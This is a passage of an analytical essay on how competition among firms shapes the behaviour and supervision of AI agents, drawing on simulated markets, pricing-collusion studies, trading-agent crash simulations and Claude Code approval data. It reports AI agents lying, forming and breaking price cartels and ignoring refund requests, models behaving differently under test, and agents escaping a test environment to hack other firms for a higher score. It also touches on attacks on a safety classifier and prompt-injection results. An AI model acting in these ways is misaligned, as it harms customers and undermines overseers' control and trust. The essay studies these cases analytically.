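Qualities other than honesty are also at risk. If AI agents do people's shopping, sellers will have reason to provide whatever those agents reward. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, used a simulated market to study what agents might reward. Each customer has an agent that searches for a restaurant or building contractor, asks about prices and services, and accepts an offer. Other agents answer for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

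A customer's gain from an order is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V* is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items requested. *F* is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average at a restaurant with parking, so *V* is $40. A suitable meal for $22 brings a gain of $18, and one for $17 brings a gain of $23. A $15 meal at a restaurant without parking brings a loss of $15.

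Every model chose the first offer to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and the third offer often had almost no chance. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model in one of the tests, chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business's position in the list of search results hardly affected the leading models' choices.

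In the example, a restaurant that answers first could win the order at $22 while a rival is still preparing a $17 offer. The restaurant would then gain more from faster software than from better food or lower prices. Stock exchanges rank offers by price before arrival time, so a market where the first offer can win regardless of price could reward speed even more than the exchanges that set off the race between trading firms.

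No restaurant in the experiment gave up quality for speed, because the businesses could not learn from earlier sales or invest in anything. The test of list position used three identical businesses. If the test of offers did too, the customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result shows that they chose hastily but not that they would accept something worse.

Another test gives better evidence of harm. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many were available, and Bansal and colleagues suspected the models of accepting poor early offers. More choice among sellers made customers worse off because the buying agents compared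 offers poorly, and newer models may compare them better.

A marketplace could reduce the reward for speed by holding all offers for a few seconds and presenting them together in random order. A customer ordering food would hardly notice the delay. Batch auctions in share trading are based on the same idea.

### Vending machines on the same street

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, lets sellers respond to one another for a simulated year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Typically, four agents each run a vending machine in the same place and sell to the same customers. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and drops out after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. Agents can see their rivals' prices and stock and can email one another.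 Their instructions tell them to make a profit and neither encourage nor forbid deception.

In July 2026 Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

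Suppose 300 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each makes 65 cents on 100 bottles, or $65. By charging $2.14, Sol makes 64 cents on all 300 bottles, or $192, while the others sell nothing. They have to cut their prices too, which is good for the customers.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Breaking them was dishonest, but keeping them would have kept prices high, so competition here was undoing a cartel rather than a safety margin. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, yet later moved toward similar agreements.

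Refunds are a better example of a safety margin because they protect customers and cost the seller money. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and processing because there was no clear penalty. A seller without rivals would have the same reason to ignore them, so this looks like profit-seeking rather than a response to competition.

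Opus 5 could also easily have afforded refunds. Sol's payments come to about $109 per run if they cover the same six runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average final balance as $11,182, so matching Sol would have cost it about 1 per cent of that. Paying refunds did not ruin Sol, though the reports differ on which model did best. Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, while TechRepublic wrote that Sol "still won". Both could be right if Sol won more of the individual runs.

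Earlier Arena results also varied between models facing similar pressure. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited a contest that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but the results came from Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

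These models behaved too differently for rivalry alone to explain their behaviour, and their training evidently makes a large difference. Competition could still favour the less honest models over time if businesses chose whichever earned the most, but GPT-5.5's win suggests that the less honest models do not always earn the most.

### Do rivals make agents less honest?

Li and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,583 emails from 20 earlier Arena runs involving 13 models, and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. About 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices, and such emails appeared in every run. The true share may be higher, because in a small test the classifier caught only 57 per cent of the emails that a human reader had flagged.

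Much of the misconduct in the flagged emails may have been carelessness. False statements of fact made up about 65 per cent of these emails and collusion about 21 per cent. Where the agent's reasoning was available, it confirmed a bad intention in 33 of 218 flagged emails, mostly attempts at collusion. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked with their banking tool. Li and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some deliberate lies.

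Unlike most experiments, the study also compares how models perform alone and among competitors. Twelve of the models had run the same kind of business alone, and their average profit fell from $3,076 to $1,447 when they competed. Nine of the twelve earned less, so competition put the agents under real financial pressure. But Li and colleagues compared only business results, not honesty. A lone agent has no competitors to email, but it can still lie to suppliers and ignore refund requests, so researchers could compare that conduct in both settings.

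Other patterns in the emails give only indirect evidence about competitive pressure. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send a flagged email, but only 196 emails were suitable for this test, too few to rule out a large effect. Agents that were short of stock had 58 per cent higher odds of sending a flagged email, but this link was weaker and less certain when models from other companies classified the emails.

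The strongest predictor of an agent sending a flagged email was having recently received one from the agent it was writing to, which multiplied the odds by 1.65. If 10 per cent of replies would otherwise be flagged, this would raise the share to about 15 per cent. Bad conduct may therefore spread between agents, somewhat as it does between the two brokers when one drops its check. But the agents may have been imitating or retaliating rather than protecting their business. Flagged emails also became less common as the simulated year went on, whereas a race to the bottom would make them more common.

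### Language models that set prices

Agents may also keep prices high without communicating, which is harder to see than collusion by email. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by having language models set prices for competing sellers. Each model saw recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a price for the next period. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

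Language models also do not need the long training that Calvano and colleagues' programs did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that the models can work in many markets from written instructions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up pricing close to cost there. After ten million periods, 20 of 21 pairings had done so, leaving out those that involved one unusually stubborn learning method. The result for language models depended on how the researchers connected them to the market:

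- **One price at a time.** Models that saw the full history of prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when they faced each other.
- **A plan for many periods.** Models that saw only a summary, and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, moved toward cost when they faced each other.
- **A mixture.** In some markets that combined different arrangements, one model held a high price and the other learned to undercut it. The first then cut its own price from time to time to win some sales before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost.

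A shop can therefore change how it competes without changing the model or telling it to collude. A possible remedy is to give models less detail about rivals' prices, which might make coordination harder. But a seller that benefits from high prices has no reason to do this.

Bichler and colleagues also found that language models earned more than many ordinary learning programs, because those programs were still trying out prices at random. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other possible price would have earned. Competition may still push sellers to adopt language models, and buyers may then pay more once those models face one another.

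Collusion may be less common in real markets than in these tests, because rival firms are likely to use different systems. Li and colleagues cite research by Keppo and others in which collusion weakened when the agents differed from one another as they would in practice. But the mixed markets in Bichler and colleagues' study show that variety does not always bring prices down to cost.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

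In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less on good information. Goldstein's paper *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, written for the European Central Bank's June 2026 forum in Sintra, summarised two studies by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The simulated speculators in these studies learn by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues used.

An invented example shows what the speculators gain by buying less. Two of them learn that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. For simplicity, both pay the final price for all their shares.

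| | Each buys | Price rises by | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing** | 40,000 shares | 80 cents | $16,000 |
| **Colluding** | 30,000 shares | 60 cents | $18,000 |

If one trader breaks the arrangement and buys 45,000 shares, it earns $20,250 and the other earns only $13,500. The arrangement therefore needs some way to discourage cheating. Other investors lose from the arrangement because the price reflects only half of the news instead of two-thirds.

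The simulated speculators colluded when there was little random trading in the market and when there was a lot, but not in between. When there was little, an unusual price move revealed that one of them had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by trading aggressively too. When there was a lot, the programs learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trading, even when it would have been profitable. Goldstein calls this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market became less liquid and prices less informative.

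The other study gave the programs some ability to plan ahead. When a share's value rose, they bought together until its price went too high, then sold gradually as the price fell back. Their profits came from investors who buy because a price is already rising. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls them positive-feedback investors. The programs learned to trade this way without communicating, and their trading made prices less stable.

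Goldstein argues that such experiments should apply well to real markets because being in a laboratory does not change an algorithm's behaviour, as it might a human volunteer's. But the experimental market is still artificial. Real speculators face newcomers, human traders and rivals that change their methods, any of which could disrupt an arrangement that took many rounds to learn. Goldstein also notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot yet look for the same behaviour in real trading.

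### Market makers that do not collude

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, found no evidence of collusion among market makers, which are programs that quote buying and selling prices. Their results can also be used to compare one market maker with two. Agents A and B1 learned to maximise their own profit, while B2 learned to reduce its rival's. The spreads and profits below are in the simulation's units.

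| Market makers | Spread each quoted | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| **A alone** | 4.96 | 506 |
| **B1 alone** | 4.19 | 437 |
| **A and B1** | 4.99 and 4.25 | 467 |
| **B1 and a copy of itself** | 4.24 and 4.24 | 442 |
| **A and B2** | 5.05 and 2.96 | 342 |

The two profit-seeking agents, A and B1, both quoted slightly wider spreads when competing with each other than they had alone. B2 was the only agent that offered investors a much better deal, and it did so because its training rewarded it for taking profit from a rival. The experiment shows more clearly that the agents did not coordinate than that competition brought its usual benefits.

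The design also made collusion difficult. The agents could not see each other's prices, and B1 and B2 had trained against a version of A that no longer learned, so none of them could easily detect a price cut and punish it. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that an outside random process set the share's value, so the agents could not manipulate it. Their study therefore does not contradict Goldstein's results, which come from a market where the speculators' orders move the price.

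### Hundreds of agents that sell at once

Agents can also cause harm together without competing or colluding, by reacting in the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models shares and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that, in 2000, cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes.

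Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made these decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the agents sold their whole holding within the same decision cycle. In another test, without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a 9.2 per cent drop, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, to 17.3 per cent.

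More agents do not bring much more independent judgement if they use similar models. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair's errors have the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* forecasters are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. A correlation of about 0.68 gives 1.4 for ten forecasters, and even 400 of them would be worth only about 1.5. The quantitative funds of 2007 had a similar problem when they held the same shares.

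Wang and Saxena also tested remedies. Their simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the price bands that American exchanges adopted after the flash crash, did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Two controls outside the language model removed both the crash after the headline and the deepening of the other crash. One automatically freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other sets a firm limit on losses.

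Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none described such a freeze. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were academic designs with no customers to lose, so competition probably doesn't explain the omission. A freeze would slow a trading firm very little, as would the kill switch that Knight's order router lacked.

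## What the market cases predict for competing AI agents

Companies that use AI agents must decide how closely to supervise them, while competing with rivals that face the same choice. The market cases suggest that competition most threatens protections that slow a company down or reduce its sales, that customers can't see, and that mainly benefit people other than the customer. Making a protection visible to customers helps only when they are the people it protects. Drivers could see whether an emissions test was strict, but the test mainly protected others, and drivers went where it was lax. The table applies this pattern to four protections for AI agents.

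| Protection | What it costs the firm | Can the customer see it? | Whom it mainly protects | Expected pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human approval of actions** | Time | Yes | The user, sometimes others | Moderate |
| **Spending limits** | A few sales | Yes | Whoever would bear the loss | Low for shoppers |
| **Testing before release** | Time | Hardly | Users and outsiders | High |
| **Refusal of harmful requests** | Sales | Yes, and some customers object | Outsiders | High |

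These ratings are judgements, but they lead to testable predictions. If competition is the cause, testing and refusals should weaken before shoppers' spending limits do, and they should weaken most when a rival has just released a better product or won a customer. If protections weaken just as fast at firms without close rivals, convenience or carelessness is a better explanation.

### Approving an agent's actions

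The best evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many had evidently switched from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong.

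Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they still paid attention to larger decisions. In August, Anthropic began to replace the requests with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

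Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, the gap is so large that human approval in this form was probably a weak protection, much like the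 pop-up that Citigroup's trader dismissed without reading.

Convenience explains most of this decline. The testers' attention faded within a single session even though they had no competitors. Rivalry may also contribute. Anthropic reported that business users of the new mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. If the new mode caused that gain, a company that insisted on approving every command would fall behind. But the most productive teams may simply have adopted it first, and Anthropic gave no example of losing a customer because of approval requests.

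A better test would compare hobbyist programmers with companies in fast-moving markets. If both stop requiring approval for an agent's actions at the same rate, competition has little effect on that choice. The answer also matters for the remedy, because under a uniform rule requiring approval of every action, people would go back to clicking "approve" without paying attention to what they were approving.

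The classifier also creates a risk because every user of the new mode relies on it, just as the Amazon sellers who used RepricerExpress all relied on one program. Careless people make different mistakes, but an attack that gets past the classifier could work against many users on the same day. After the safety testing company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, which reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

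### Spending limits, testing and refusals

Nobody appears to have published figures on whether people are loosening their agents' spending limits. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that consumers had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. Technology and payment companies are working to automate that last step.

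Financial firms have gone somewhat further. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46 per cent of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent allowed conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent allowed broad autonomy. One survey can't show a trend, but later surveys could show whether competition loosens these limits. If it does, broad autonomy should spread fastest where firms compete on speed.

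Shoppers have good reason to want a limit on their own spending. The pressure to loosen limits should be greater where customers want to take more risk, as they did when American currency traders faced a cap on leverage, or where somebody else pays for mistakes. Breeden noted that regulators and the industry still have to settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistaken purchase. If banks always had to refund such purchases, shoppers and the makers of shopping agents would both care less about limits. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. These restrictions may protect customers, but they may also keep them from using a competitor's service.

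Testing before release should be more exposed to competitive pressure, because customers can't easily tell a well-tested model from a rushed one. Here too there is little direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause training. The escape is evidence that containment was poor, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had cut its testing to keep up with rivals. The pause is also evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a company from stopping alone.

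Researchers could test the prediction by recording how many days outside testers get with each model before its release. If rivalry is reducing this protection, testers should get fewer days when a competitor's release is close. The prediction fails if they get the same number of days or more.

The clearest case of competitive pressure involves a refusal by Anthropic. The company would not let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk." TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that Google and OpenAI were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees at the two companies urged their employers to resist the military's pressure to loosen restrictions.

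This resembles the position of a broker that keeps its check while its rivals compete for the customer. In their letter, with its slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", employees tried to hold all the companies to the same limits. But the customer was a government that could punish a supplier, unlike an ordinary buyer, so rivalry was only part of the pressure. Negotiations also don't show that either rival agreed to the two uses. The prediction would fail if the companies that refuse such work keep refusing it and their competitors refuse it too.

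### Where the comparison breaks

Stock markets have central points where a rule can take effect. Every order reaches an exchange through a registered broker, so the SEC could require brokers to check every order. An AI agent, by contrast, may send an email, change a program and buy a plane ticket within one task, each through a different company's system. The company that supplies the model could apply a rule to its own customers, but it has no control over open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that users can more easily disable or remove the safeguards on such models.

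Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did on the evening of the flash crash, and Knight Capital could count its loss in dollars. But if an agent leaks a medical record, nobody can recall it, and the harm is hard to measure. Most agent actions are less serious. In a sample of nearly a million actions that other companies' software took through Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude itself classified the actions. Nearly half of them involved software engineering, so the irreversible share could rise as agents take on other work.

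Other differences favour agents. Knight's old code could not detect that it was buying unwanted shares, whereas an agent can read a rule, explain what it plans to do and stop when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But an agent may not obey a rule it understands. In the vending machine simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and later moved toward it. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so their explanations are a poor substitute for outside controls.

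Customers may also pay for reliability. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic advertised its results on a test of prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or file tries to take control of an agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its safeguard by the time the results appeared. But a company that uses such figures to attract customers is competing to be safer, at least against attacks that would harm those customers.

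In finance, fear of accidents is also slowing the use of agents. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in their jobs for a while. The traders have an interest in believing this, but if they are right, clients are rewarding caution, and competition should weaken human supervision more slowly than it weakened brokers' checks.

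### Kill switches and personal responsibility

Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Such a control would apply to all firms at once. But a control triggered by price movements may act too late, as the price bands did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

A kill switch that stops only AI agents would have to identify their orders. Business Quarter notes that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Exchanges would probably need the same information to stop agents without stopping everyone else's trading.

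Breeden also doubted that a person can approve everything agents do, calling reliance on this "unlikely to be realistic". Anthropic's experiment supports her, since people approved most of the dangerous commands even when they saw every request. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority plans to hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing by their firms' agents. Like the penalty in the two-broker game, this would discourage every firm from dropping a check. It would do less to prevent honest mistakes, since Rule 15c3-5 already required Knight's chief executive to certify the firm's controls each year, yet the firm's own review had missed the gaps in them.

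Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about trading agents for several years. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) discussed how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's summary, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he was concerned that semi-autonomous agents could collude in ways that evade detection or make markets more volatile. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

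Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions remained limited.

No single rule is likely to deal with everything on Hall's list. Preventing collusion requires stronger competition between agents, while handling a sudden loss of liquidity requires traders with enough capital to keep buying. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on Project Logos, which simulates a market with AI portfolio managers to find out which features of the agents' design lead them to buy or sell together.

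### Changing the market's rules

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that making each agent safe is not enough if the market rewards bad behaviour. Their main example is the race for speed. An agent that learns from its profits will learn to race on an exchange that processes orders one at a time, but it has much less reason to race in a batch auction.

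One paper proposes describing a market's rules in a formal mathematical language, so that designers can prove some of the market's properties before anyone trades. For example, a designer could prove that the system always respects the priority of orders and never leaves a possible trade uncompleted. Such a proof can't show how agents will exploit the rules, because that also depends on what they want and learn. The paper reports no experiment, but its central claim has support from the stock market, where well-run firms raced because of the exchange's design. The approach suits auctions and online marketplaces better than agents that work through email, where no one designs the whole system.

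### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, are more concerned with programs that interact without their owners' knowledge. They imagine several electricity companies whose programs switch on customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. If all the programs do this at 2 am, the sudden demand could cause a blackout, even though each program worked as intended. Chiodo and Müller propose a register of algorithmic systems, licences for the people who develop and deploy them, and requirements to monitor the systems.

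Part of their argument is arithmetic. Among *n* systems there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, so 20 systems can form 190 pairs and 10 can form 45. Halving the number of systems therefore removes about three-quarters of the possible interactions. But this counts every pair as equally dangerous. A licensing system that left only a few approved models could reduce unexpected interactions but make more agents sell at once, as Wang and Saxena's did.

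A register could at least provide basic facts. Economists studying German petrol stations had to guess which ones used pricing software by looking for changes in their behaviour, and a register would have listed them. The advertising industry's experience suggests that a register also needs someone to check it. Publishers adopted ads.txt quickly once Google's buying software relied on it, but nobody properly checked sellers.json.

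### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for help in preparing a common limit, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

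This is the closest thing in AI so far to the hockey players' secret vote, and it is better evidence of competitive pressure than the SEC had for naked access. But the signers chose to take part and made their names public, and most of them do not set their companies' policy. Signing also required little of them, since the statement would not by itself delay any product. Support would be more convincing if the companies accepted a specific limit that delayed their own next release.

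The limit would also have to cover enough competitors. Axios reported that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, and that open-weight models there are closing the gap. In Schelling's terms, there may be fewer American companies than *k*, the smallest number of competitors that would gain by restraining themselves together. That would explain why the signers asked for an international effort.

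Critics argue that such rules entrench incumbents. If required tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 40 per cent. A pause also protects whoever is ahead when it starts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Altman may well believe this, but OpenAI would be among the companies best able to afford the rules.

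The market cases give the charge some support. The SEC expected that its rule on brokers' checks might push small firms to merge or leave, and Germany's limit on petrol price rises seems to have raised price margins. Neither example shows that a common limit on AI would be a pretext, and much would depend on the details. A published safety test that any company can take, with public help for small ones, would leave more room for newcomers than a licence that officials can refuse at their discretion.
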